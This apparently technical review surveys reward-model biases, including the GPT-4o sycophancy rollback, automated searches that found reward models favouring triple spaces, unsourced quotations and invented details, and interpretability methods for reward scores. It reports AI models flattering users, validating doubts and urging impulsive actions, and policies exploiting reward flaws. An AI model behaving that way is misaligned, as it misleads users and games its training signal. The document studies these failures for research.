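To see how common positive gaps are, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set. In some prompts the user tentatively suggests an answer, and in others the user challenges the assistant's first answer by asking whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses after being told to support the user's position and 64 after being told to put accuracy first. A reward model scored all 128 responses. The researchers then subtracted the prompt's average score from each, which doesn't change the gap between the two groups.

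The mean reward was higher for agreeing with the user than for correcting them on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. All three are small and fairly old, and the results of Fein and colleagues suggest that newer ones differ widely.

The instructions may also have changed more than agreement. Responses written to support the user could be warmer, less hedged or of a different length, and the researchers acknowledge they did not control for these differences. Some prompts have no false belief to correct. In one template, the user suggests the correct answer, and one question asks for the assistant's favourite colour. If the 30 to 40 percent includes such prompts, some of the positive gaps are harmless.

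The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of best-of-n. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and sampled new responses from a different language model, without telling it to agree with or correct the user. As n increased, the selected responses agreed with users more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. The example above shows that this result was not guaranteed, because a mean gap does not capture the shape of the distribution. The result also suggests why optimization can have mixed effects on sycophancy, since the overall change depends on the balance between the two kinds of prompt.

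A version of the same policy trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the original across all the prompts. But that version was an existing public model, so the comparison doesn't link the increase to the gaps the researchers had measured.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

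OpenAI's shorter post from earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. The later post describes a combination of changes in the update: a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believed that user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses.

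This could happen without a fault in the primary signal. If the total reward is a weighted sum of two signals, its mean reward gap is w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂. Suppose the primary signal has a gap of −1 and user feedback has a gap of +2. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.25, the total gap is −0.5, and weak optimization reduces agreement. With w₂ = 0.75, the total gap is +0.5, and agreement increases.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither post gives the signals' weights or results for a version trained without the feedback reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed. The posts also don't explain what in the primary signal had discouraged sycophancy.

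OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its launch process. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it partly because users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI's measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had added the same kind of feedback to the reward, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing a bias in that feedback.

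### Whether agreement belongs in the residual

Developers can reasonably disagree about which named criterion, if any, covers agreement with the user. They could count it under helpfulness, since some users want reassurance. If annotators rate agreeable answers as more helpful for that reason, the unexplained part of the score shrinks, but a policy can still raise its score just as much by agreeing.

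Another option is to treat sycophancy as a failure of honesty. OpenAI did so in part after the rollback, when it promised more safeguards for honesty and transparency. This covers agreement with false claims, which HelpSteer's correctness rating should also penalize. But a response can be flattering without containing a false statement, for instance if it praises a poem's best line and ignores the rest.

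OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, organizes the company's current guidelines around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), these include human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, and care for the circumstances of those affected. Selective praise could also conflict with either of these values.

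Some evidence also supports treating agreement as a separate preference. Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs predicted annotators' choices even when their regression included truthfulness, though noise in GPT-4's truthfulness labels could explain part of that effect. Some agreement has little to do with truth. The grading scheme of Bhattacharjee and colleagues has a category for beliefs based on faith or values, which a response should neither endorse nor challenge.

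In practice, whether agreement with the user is part of the residual depends on whether the developer rates it separately. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, but the company had no evaluation that measured it. By contrast, Eshuijs and colleagues used an exploitation rating that counted echoing a user's politics as exploitation, and this rating explained most of the variance in reward on political questions.

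Naming a criterion can also introduce a reward for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded validating users' views and penalized challenging them. The researchers then trained a small language model against each rubric and, separately, against a rubric for the opposite value. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 percent with the original rubrics and 36.9 percent with the opposites, and it was higher with the original rubric for every value. The researchers had chosen these 20 values because they expected this effect, and randomly chosen values raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others. Naming sycophancy itself does not ensure that a reward penalizes it. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward fitted to AI preferences that gave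 sycophancy a positive weight, even though the written principles behind those preferences discouraged it.

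## Searching for unnamed features from outside the reward model

Researchers suspected that length, formatting and agreement with the user affected scores before they tested for these effects. Finding a preference that nobody suspects requires a way to generate hypotheses. Movva and colleagues generate them from preference data, but an auditor may not have that data, and the reward model can also inherit preferences from its base model that the data doesn't contain. An auditor who can run the reward model can instead look for unsuspected preferences in its scores.

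Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automate this search in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. A language model reads scored responses and suggests features that the reward model might favour. Their program tests each suggestion, and the language model revises the most promising ones. The goal is to find features that raise the reward but make the response worse according to a separate judge.

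### How the search works

The search runs separately on 20 topics, such as political opinions and Python debugging, each with its own set of synthetic prompts. Six language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model then sees several answers to one prompt, sorted by score, and proposes features that distinguish the high-scoring ones. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores before this step, so the answers with the highest reward look like the worst. This steers the language model toward proposing flaws rather than the usual strengths of a good answer. The first round has 64 candidate features.

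To test a candidate feature A, a language model adds it to existing answers. Its instructions are to change as little as possible, keep the length and tone, and leave any mistakes alone. Each original answer and its rewritten version form a counterfactual pair, which gives two measurements:

R(A) = average of [r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A)]

J(A) = share of pairs in which the judge prefers the version with A

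The judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5. The prompt offset cancels out of R(A).

A filter then removes up to 40 percent of the candidates for low R, which must be zero or negative, and up to 30 percent for high J, which must be at least one half. From the rest, the program keeps the 16 closest to the Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate beats on both measures. For example, a candidate with R = 2 and J = 0.4 and one with R = 1 and J = 0.1 can both be on the frontier. A candidate with R = 0.8 and J = 0.3 cannot, because the one with R = 1 has both a larger reward gain and a lower judge win rate.

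In each of the next four rounds, a language model writes four variations of every surviving feature, taking into account how that feature's ancestors performed. The search then selects among the survivors and their variations using a new sample of prompts. Over five rounds, it tests 64 + 4 × 64 = 320 candidates per topic and keeps 10.

With so many candidates, some will do well by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore retest the finalists on held-out prompts, using three models to do the rewriting. They apply a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of candidates tested, and require a corrected value below 0.05 for both the reward gain and the judge's disapproval. Finally, they remove duplicates and features that people wouldn't find undesirable.

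### What it found in one reward model

Wang and colleagues searched Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-Llama-8B above), which ranked first on RewardBench 2 at the time. They found 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. They then tested these on another set of unseen prompts, using a stricter threshold of 0.01 and requiring each result to hold for at least two of the three rewriting models. Ten candidates passed for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows some of the 17, with ranges across the three rewriting models.

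| Topic | Added feature | Reward gain | Judge win rate (%) | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 2 | Yes |
| Made-up events | Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | 1.10 to 1.29 | 8 to 18 | Yes |
| AI consciousness | Claim to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 11 to 12 | Yes |
| Conspiracy theories | Statement that vigilance shows responsible skepticism | 0.24 to 1.05 | 9 to 36 | Yes |
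| Conspiracy theories | Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.46 to 3.20 | 17 to 26 | Yes |
| Python debugging | "Hope this helps!" at the end | 0.88 to 0.96 | 50 | No |
| TikTok ideas | Long bullets or paragraphs | 0.27 to 6.37 | 18 to 33 | No |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gain of 1.2 points corresponds to a 77 percent chance that a person prefers the version with triple spaces, but the judge preferred that version in 2 percent of pairs.

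### From a typo to triple spaces

The triple-space feature began with a typo in one of the sampled answers, which led the language model to propose spelling errors as a feature. The table shows how that idea changed over the following rounds.

| Round | Feature | Reward gain | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
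| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The reward model penalized the first two features. They probably survived because the judge disfavored them so strongly that they were near the Pareto frontier. None of the sampled answers contained triple spaces, so comparing those answers could not have revealed the preference.

The preference also depends heavily on the topic. When Wang and colleagues added triple spaces to answers on 20 topics, the reward rose by 2.37 points for conspiracy theories and 2.31 for questions about the assistant's consciousness. It fell by 2.20 points for Python debugging and 3.68 for workplace emails. Eleven topics had a clear gain and seven a clear loss. The average across all 20 is about 0.07 points, so an audit that weighted the topics equally would have found almost no effect.

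More ordinary features can behave the same way. For this reward model, adding a list changed the reward by an average of 0.02 points on a broad mixture of prompts and by 2.30 points on requests for how-to guides.

### When a finding is part of a broader preference

The search found that the reward model favours unsourced quotations in answers to questions about made-up events. In one example, a user asks about a newspaper correction, and the original answer says the assistant can't provide information about specific articles. The rewritten answer adds that the paper's editor-in-chief, Jane Doe, said, "That's false."

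Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation was one example of a wider preference for invented details. They wrote a broader description by hand, asking for specific details that were false but not obviously false. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, about twice the gain from quotations, but the judge preferred the invented version in only 15.6 percent of pairs. The rewriting models had to preserve whether the answer refused or complied, so replacing a refusal with an answer should not explain the gain.

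A developer who penalized only unsourced quotations might therefore leave most of the problem unfixed. The search favours narrow descriptions because it targets features that a rewriting model can add with a small edit.

### How much the search misses

To estimate what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted preferences for three features: an opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. They used a single reward model to simulate both the reward model's score and the judge's score, then raised the first and lowered the second when a feature was present. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them.

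The language model often proposed the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. Its success depended more on how many of the sampled answers had the feature than on the noise, and was highest when the feature was neither rare nor nearly universal. This suggests that the language model partly lists whatever varies among the answers, so the later tests must determine which features affect the reward. Each condition had only ten trials, and the experiment covered only the proposal step. All three features are also easy to name, so the results provide little evidence about subtler preferences.

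Revising candidates over several rounds should help with features that are rare in the samples. Wang and colleagues compared the five-round search with a three-round version and a flat search that tested all 320 candidates at once. On the six topics where any candidates survived validation, the five-round search generally found the strongest and most varied biases, and the flat search did worst. Wang and colleagues ran each version only once, so the evidence for this advantage is tentative.

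### What a rewrite changes

The reward gain measures the effect of the whole rewrite, which may change more than the intended feature. In the TikTok result, the same instruction to use long bullets or paragraphs raised the reward by 6.37 points with one rewriting model and by 0.27 with another, so the two models must have made quite different edits. Requiring agreement between rewriting models screened out this candidate, but it can't detect a side effect that all three models share.

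Several of the features that passed may have such a side effect. In the published examples for conspiracy theories and unethical requests, many original answers are bare refusals such as "I can't help with that." Adding mental health advice to these answers also makes them longer and more considerate. The reward model may favour almost any relevant sentence added to a bare refusal.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model grade the rewrites, and at least 95 percent received a 9 or 10 out of 10 for changing only what was necessary. These scores suggest that obvious errors are rare, but a grader can miss the same small changes as the model that made them.

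Another check is to remove a feature as well as add it. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asks a language model why a reward model scored one response above another, then adds the proposed feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. When GPT-4o proposed the features, adding them raised the reward 46 to 50 percent of the time, depending on the reward model, but only 35 to 38 percent of the features passed both tests. Of those that passed the first test, 22 to 30 percent failed the second. Smaller language models trained on the reward model's reactions did better, with 38 to 48 percent of their features passing both. Most plausible explanations still failed at least one test, so an auditor should treat an untested explanation as a guess.

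### Rewriting twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, propose a correction for unintended changes. Suppose the reward is the sum of f, which depends on the feature of interest, and g, which depends on everything the rewriting model might change by accident. If the original response has the feature and the rewritten one doesn't, the difference between their scores is

[f(with) − f(without)] + [g(original) − g(rewritten once)]

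The second bracket is the error. RATE asks the language model to rewrite the response again to restore the feature, and compares the two rewritten versions:

[f(with) − f(without)] + [g(rewritten twice) − g(rewritten once)]

If both rewrites tend to make the same accidental changes, the second bracket averages zero. This requires that the changes don't depend on whether the model is adding or removing the feature, and that their effect on the reward simply adds to the feature's effect, as in the formula.

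To test the method, Reber and colleagues put typos into film reviews that began with a vowel and measured whether the vowel affected the score from FsfairX. The vowel should have almost no effect. One review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, but also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowers the score by two points, whereas comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Over the whole dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly wrong.

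The correction also changes estimates for real reward models: the effect of length was much smaller under RATE than in a simple comparison of long and short responses. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. Their explanation probably doesn't cover every case, because the experiments on math solutions described earlier show that length can still affect scores when correctness is held fixed.

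Double rewriting fails when a side effect occurs in only one direction. In one published example, GPT-4o rewrote a response about a criminal justice degree to make it more negative. The rewrite changed a claim about what the degree can do into one about what it cannot do, and ArmoRM's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. Restoring the positive tone brought the score back to 0.109. RATE attributes the whole 0.07-point difference to tone, although the negative version also reversed the factual claim.

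RATE can only measure a feature that someone specifies, so it can't find an unsuspected one. But it could check the candidates from an automated search, where the original answers often come from small models and a stronger model rewrites them. An even simpler check for triple spaces would be to insert them with a program, which would leave the words unchanged.

### The judge as a standard of quality

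The search can find a preference only if the judge doesn't share it. The language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges favoured flattering answers. If the search used such a judge, the filter would usually miss flattery, however much the reward model favoured it. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 disapproved of telling conspiracy theorists that their vigilance was responsible skepticism, so it doesn't share every preference for flattery.

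The judge can also penalize something reasonable. It usually preferred the answer that didn't suggest seeking support if a conspiracy theory is causing distress, though some people would welcome that suggestion. Wang and colleagues screened the candidates themselves, but they don't report testing whether independent annotators agree with the judge on these pairs.

Requiring the judge to prefer answers without a feature excludes some clearly spurious preferences. Adding "Hope this helps!" to answers about Python raised the reward by about 0.9 points with every rewriting model, but the judge's win rate was exactly 50 percent, so the phrase failed the final test. A search for everything the named criteria leave unexplained would have to keep such neutral features too.

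### Searching for failures instead of features

Another approach is to look for responses that the reward model scores wrongly, without first proposing a reason. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) does this with a method called REFORM, which looks for good responses that score below a known bad one and bad responses that score above a known good one.

To find good responses that the reward model underrates, REFORM starts with a policy trained to produce responses that people prefer. At each step, the reward model scores the unfinished response with each of the policy's five most likely next tokens added. REFORM favours the token that gives the lowest score, while also taking fluency into account. The policy is meant to keep the response good while the choice of tokens lowers its reward. To find bad responses that the reward model overrates, REFORM uses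 a policy trained on reversed preferences and favours tokens that raise the score. Reward models are trained on complete responses, so their scores for unfinished ones are only a rough guide.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on reward models trained on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, another safety dataset. They compared it with random edits and with a method that uses a language model to change responses along a list of attributes. REFORM was better at finding underrated good responses. The other methods could also find overrated bad responses, where REFORM's coverage was weaker. Allowing more than five tokens at each step exposed more failures but made the text less readable.

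Some of the failures it finds are debatable. One underrated response refuses to help with a cyberattack but is full of spelling mistakes and random capital letters, so it may deserve to lose some points for its writing. Refusing is still better than helping, but the reward model gave the refusal −1.21 and gave 2.08 to a response that described how to carry out the attack.

The researchers generated such failures for 5 percent of the training pairs, added them to the data with the correct preference, and retrained the reward model from scratch. They then measured how much its accuracy dropped when they altered test responses by adding padding, capital letters, repetition or misspellings. The 2026 version of *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* reports that robustness improved by 35 to 45 percent on average, though the retrained models did slightly worse with capital letters. With a 7-billion-parameter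 model, accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 percent on HH-RLHF and from 68.8 to 67.0 percent on BeaverTails.

REFORM can find failures that nobody knows how to describe, but it produces a collection of texts rather than explanations. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that explaining the failures requires further analysis of what those texts have in common. Any explanation would then need the same kind of test as the candidates from an automated search, because a garbled refusal differs from a clear one in many ways at once.

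## Reading unnamed features from the reward model's activations

The searches described so far use only a reward model's scores. An auditor who has the model's weights can also examine how the model computes those scores. The score is the dot product r = h · w, where h is the final activation vector and w is the scalar head's weight vector, so splitting h into a sum of vectors also splits the score into a sum of contributions, one from each vector.

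### Splitting a score into contributions

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Movva and colleagues applied to preference data, can supply the parts. After training on the activation vectors of many responses, it approximates each vector as a constant b plus a few active features. Feature i has a fixed direction dᵢ and a value fᵢ that varies from response to response. If ε is whatever the approximation misses, then

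h = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + ε

Taking the dot product with w gives

r = b·w + f₁(d₁·w) + f₂(d₂·w) + … + ε·w

The score gains dᵢ·w points for each unit of feature i, and an auditor can calculate this number for every feature without scoring any text. Multiplying it by the feature's value in a response gives the feature's contribution to that response's score.

The table applies this to the two earlier photosynthesis explanations, which scored 8.5 and 7.5. The scores, features and feature values are all invented.

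| Part of the score | Numbered list | Plain paragraphs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Plant biology (0.5 points per unit) | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 0 |
| Ordered steps (0.4 points per unit) | 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | +0.6 |
| Linking words (0.1 points per unit) | 0 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Reconstruction error | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Score | 8.5 | 7.5 | +1.0 |

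Ordered steps explain 0.6 points of the gap. Another 0.5 points come from the reconstruction error, which has no description, so the method explains only part of the residual.

The features also don't correspond directly to the residual, because some may track named criteria such as correctness. An auditor could remove the part that named criteria explain by regressing each feature's contribution on the five ratings and the prompt offsets, as before with the whole score. Because least squares is linear, the unexplained parts of the contributions and of the reconstruction error add up exactly to the residual e(x, y). The studies below choose features in other ways, mostly by their effect on the score or by how much they differ between preferred and rejected responses.

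### Reconstruction error and normalization

An autoencoder can reconstruct the activations well and still miss what matters for the score. Suppose h = (10, 1) and w = (0, 1), so the score is 1. A reconstruction of (10, 0) captures 99 percent of the squared length of h and none of the score. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reduce this problem by adding a second term to the training loss, where ĥ is the reconstruction:

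‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(h·w − ĥ·w)²

The second term penalizes errors along w.

Beigi and colleagues applied this to a reward they inferred from a policy's responses before and after reinforcement learning. In tests where they knew the true reward, the inferred scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 with it. For a reward that favoured length, they found 22 suspicious features, which covered wordy elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding. One apparent bias may therefore involve many features inside the model. To find these features, the researchers needed roughly 100 to 500 responses that exploited the reward, so the method can't reveal a kind of exploitation that nobody has noticed.

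Reconstruction errors can be large. *SteerRM* replaced activations in Llama-based reward models with reconstructions from autoencoders trained on the base model. This changed the score by 0.65 to 1.14 points in the first ten layers, depending on the layer, and erratically in later layers. Training a reward model probably alters its later layers most, and those are closest to w.

Normalization causes a different problem. Many networks rescale the activation vector just before the scalar head, roughly by dividing it by its length. The formula above is exact only if the auditor decomposes the vector after this step. Suppose the vector before normalization is (3, 4) and w = (1, 0). The length is 5, so the score is 3/5 = 0.6. If one feature supplies (3, 0) and another supplies (0, 4), the second contributes nothing under the formula, because it is at right angles to w. But removing it shortens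 the vector to a length of 3, and the score rises to 3/3 = 1.

### Features in an early preference model

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features in a reward model with about 7 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF. They trained autoencoders with about 32,000 features at each of six layers. To measure a feature's effect, they removed it from the activations, ran the remaining layers and recorded how the score changed. A dot product with w wouldn't give the full effect, because the remaining layers still process the feature. To save computation, they first used a linear approximation to pick the 300 most promising features.

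The reward model scored responses lower for repeated text, web addresses and "I don't know", and higher for thanks and admissions that the user was right. Removing the "I don't know" feature raised one response's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score.

The preference data partly explains why the reward model penalizes web addresses. A commenter on the post counted 940 pairs in which only the rejected response contained "https://" and 199 in which only the preferred one did. Annotators may have been right to reject invented links, but the model scored a response with a fake link even lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris.

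The features did not fully account for these preferences. Removing the five strongest web-address features did not close the gap between responses with and without links. Some features seemed to represent film titles and famous names, but Riggs couldn't use them to change the scores of new prompts. He later suspected that they responded to items in a list. The autoencoders for later layers were harder to interpret and reconstructed the activations less well. The search covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps, so it could have missed features that affect closer comparisons.

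Another commenter asked whether this was any better than reading high-scoring responses, guessing a pattern and testing it by editing text. Riggs replied that features can also show what else an edit changed, for example when shortening a response also removes its final punctuation. That would help detect the unintended changes that complicate the rewriting experiments described earlier.

### An autoencoder inside the reward model

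Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid reconstruction error by changing the design of the reward model. Their model, SARM, keeps only the first half of a Llama 3 network. The encoder of a pretrained autoencoder turns the activations at that point into feature values z, and the scalar head works directly on those values:

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + …

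SARM never reconstructs the activation vector, so the score is exactly the sum of the feature contributions. Information that the encoder discards can't affect the score. The explanation of a score is still long, because the settings for the largest version imply 65,536 features, of which up to 192 can be active for one response.

This version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for an older, larger Skywork reward model, so the design need not make a reward model less accurate. The score fell to 68.4 when the researchers replaced the pretrained encoder with a randomly initialized layer of the same size.

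The feature descriptions are less reliable than the arithmetic. GPT-4o wrote them after reading passages that activated each feature. One feature, described as ethical considerations, has a positive weight, but its published examples include a routine offer to answer further questions. If the feature responds to such closings in general, SARM rewards politeness that the description labels as ethics. Another feature, described as derogatory and offensive, has a negative weight and was active on a mild joke about tourists in a bar.

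Zhang and colleagues also selected a safety feature and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred responses to RewardBench 2's safety prompts and barely changed for everything else. By the formula, the edit can change a score only when the feature is active, so the feature must be active mainly on those responses. But many of them are refusals, so the feature might respond to the wording of a refusal without representing whether refusing is right.

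### Safety features and the ones left out

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, searched for safety features in reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, which they had trained on about 102,000 safety-related pairs. For each of 16,384 features, they added up its activity over all the chosen responses (a⁺) and all the rejected ones (a⁻), and calculated

s = (a⁺ − a⁻) / (a⁺ + a⁻ + C)

The constant C prevents rarely active features from getting extreme values. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the highest-ranked features were to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that received the top rating. In a check on 500 features, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80 percent of the time.

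A feature's description can be misleading without the sign of its s. GPT-4o described the highest-ranked feature as content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, but its s was +0.59, so it was more active in the chosen responses. A likely reason is that safe responses often name the harm they warn against.

To test the features, Shi and colleagues used them to find the training pairs that most strongly favoured safe behaviour, reversed the labels of those pairs (5 percent of the total), and retrained. The smaller model's safety score on RewardBench fell from 92.3 to 71.8, while its score for ordinary chat rose slightly, from 89.4 to 91.3. When they instead reversed the pairs with the largest reward gaps, safety fell to 77.7 and chat to 57.5. The 32 features therefore identify pairs from which the model learns safety. The experiment doesn't show how much each feature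 contributes to the reward, because s measures activity and doesn't include w.

The relevance filter also discards features that separate chosen from rejected responses but are unrelated to safety. Shi and colleagues treat these as spurious patterns to remove, but an auditor looking for unnamed preferences would want to start with them.

### Contribution and causal effect

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides a software library that splits h by the part of the network that produced it. Each layer adds the outputs of an attention block and a feed-forward block to a running vector, so h is the sum of all these outputs, and each output's dot product with w is its contribution to the score. Nadaf applied the library to an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model and to ArmoRM, using about 695 RewardBench pairs for each. The last feed-forward block was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192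 of 200 pairs in every category reported.

A block's large contribution to the score did not imply a large causal effect. Nadaf tested this with activation patching, using one pair each on helpfulness, correctness and safety. For each preferred response, he replaced the output of one block at a time with the same block's output for the rejected response and measured how the score changed. Across the 64 blocks, the rank correlation between contribution and patching effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. In Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last feed-forward block contributed 5.6 points, more than any other, but patching it had almost no effect, while patching the first feed-forward block changed the score by 30 points.

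One reason is that a contribution includes only what a block adds directly to the final vector, while an early block also supplies input to every later layer. But the patching may exaggerate the difference because it copies activations position by position between responses with different wording, so patching an early layer partly mixes the words of one response into the other. A change of 30 points is almost five times the average score gap for Skywork's helpfulness pairs, which suggests the patch disrupted the model. Three pairs are also too few to estimate a typical correlation.

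The two measures agree for a feature in the vector that the scalar head multiplies, because no later layers can amplify or undo its effect. The feature's name could still be wrong. Nadaf built directions for six concepts from contrasting texts, much like the earlier difference-of-means probes. In Skywork, the directions for confidence and hedging both pointed toward higher reward, with cosines of 0.26 and 0.25 to w. Opposite concepts should not normally both raise the score, so the two directions probably share something other than the named concepts.

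Adding these directions to Skywork's activations raised the score, but for all six concepts the increase per unit was about 2.9 times the cosine. The intervention therefore mostly repeated the dot product and could not check whether the directions were named correctly. Agreement had the highest cosine, 0.34, but in a test with actual text, Skywork scored flattering agreement with a false claim below an honest correction. Nadaf used only two such pairs.

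The library can also decompose a score into autoencoder features. Nadaf proposed using this to test whether a few features account for most of the variation in reward, but had not yet run the experiment.

### When a feature tracks something else

A feature that separates high-scoring from low-scoring responses may track something that merely accompanies quality. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions that language models wrote during reinforcement learning. They trained an autoencoder on the activations of an ordinary Llama model processing these solutions. The features that best distinguished the two groups separated them clearly, with a silhouette score of 0.79 (1 means tight, distant clusters and 0 means overlapping ones). With all the features, the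 score was 0.005.

The selected features may reflect surface differences between the groups rather than good reasoning. Ninety-nine percent of the high-reward solutions gave a boxed final answer, compared with 69 percent of the others, and more of them properly closed their reasoning section. These two cues and length predicted a solution's group with an AUC of 0.70. A simple classifier that counted words and phrases reached about 0.84. An autoencoder trained on general text had no feature that met the researchers' threshold for distinguishing the groups.

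Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether a solution is complete. Completeness is part of quality, but a feature that tracks it is little evidence of whether the reasoning is sound. In their controls, the word-based classifier still reached 0.83 after they removed digits and phrases associated with final answers. This suggests that the features track more than completeness, and differences in vocabulary or subject matter may contribute.

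A single unit can also affect more than one criterion. For *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained small reward models on HH-RLHF's helpfulness data, its harmlessness data or both. They then zeroed the 10 percent of neurons most active on the relevant data. In the harmlessness models, this lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points on average and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. In the helpfulness models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5.

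Tanwar and Atanasova infer that neurons for one criterion suppress the other, but general damage to the model could produce much of the same pattern. The helpfulness models consistently preferred compliance, so they scored far below chance on many harmlessness tasks. Making their choices more random would raise those scores. Nearly all the large changes in the study moved accuracy toward chance.

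Other results in the study provide better evidence of interference. In the models trained on both kinds of data, removing neurons that were important for both criteria lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. Removing those important for only one criterion lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The researchers also copied the shared neurons' activations from the single-criterion models into the combined ones. On harmlessness tasks, activations from the helpfulness and harmlessness models tended to move accuracy in opposite directions, but there was little sign of this on helpfulness tasks. An auditor who removes a unit because of an unnamed preference should therefore also check the effect on the named criteria. Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate functions that share neurons, but these experiments used raw neurons and don't test whether autoencoders do so.

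### Testing a feature's label

A feature's label can be used to predict which new texts will activate the feature and how the score will change if the feature is removed. To test the first prediction, the auditor writes texts with and without the labelled property, including near misses. For example, GPT-4o-mini described one of the formatting features in *SteerRM* as text that highlights key attributes of something, but the published examples, from a house listing to a staff introduction, all contain Markdown bold markers. The auditor could find out whether the feature responds to the highlighting or the markers by writing one text that highlights an attribute without bold and another that puts bold markers around an unimportant word.

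For the second prediction, the auditor sets the feature to zero and scores the texts again. If G is the score gap between the versions with and without the property, and G₀ is the gap after removing the feature, then the feature accounts for

1 − G₀/G

of the gap. If G is −3 and G₀ is −2, for instance, the feature explains a third of the penalty. The rest comes from other features or from the reconstruction error. Scores for texts without the property should stay the same.

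Riggs and Brinkmann ran this kind of test on repeated text, using five questions and several paraphrases of each answer. Removing the relevant features changed the scores of exact repeats most, paraphrases slightly and unrelated answers not at all, as expected from the label. Part of the penalty remained even after they removed the next few features with the largest effects. One of the included features was active on punctuation after repeated text, which would have been hard to guess from the scores alone.

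*BiasReducer* (2026) builds a similar check into training. It assigns autoencoder features to attributes such as length and confidence, then uses controlled rewrites to determine each feature's direction, such as longer and shorter versions of a response for the length feature. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but only for attributes named in advance.

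## What optimization does to the unexplained part: the theory

A reward model can have a large residual and still be safe to optimize against. To see when, write the reward as

U = V + X

where V is the true quality of a response and X, the error, is everything else in the score. All comparisons are between responses to one prompt, so the prompt offset drops out. X is not quite the same as the residual. Real quality that nobody named is part of the residual but belongs to V, and a named criterion that the reward model weights too heavily adds to X even though the ratings explain it.

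### When quality and error are normally distributed

Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 0.4 and 0.6. U then has a variance of 1, and quality supplies 40 percent of it, which is within the range of within-prompt shares that the HelpSteer2 ratings explained. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 raises U by 1.77. The average quality of responses that score u above the mean is

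E[V | U = u] = u × Cov(V, U) / Var(U)

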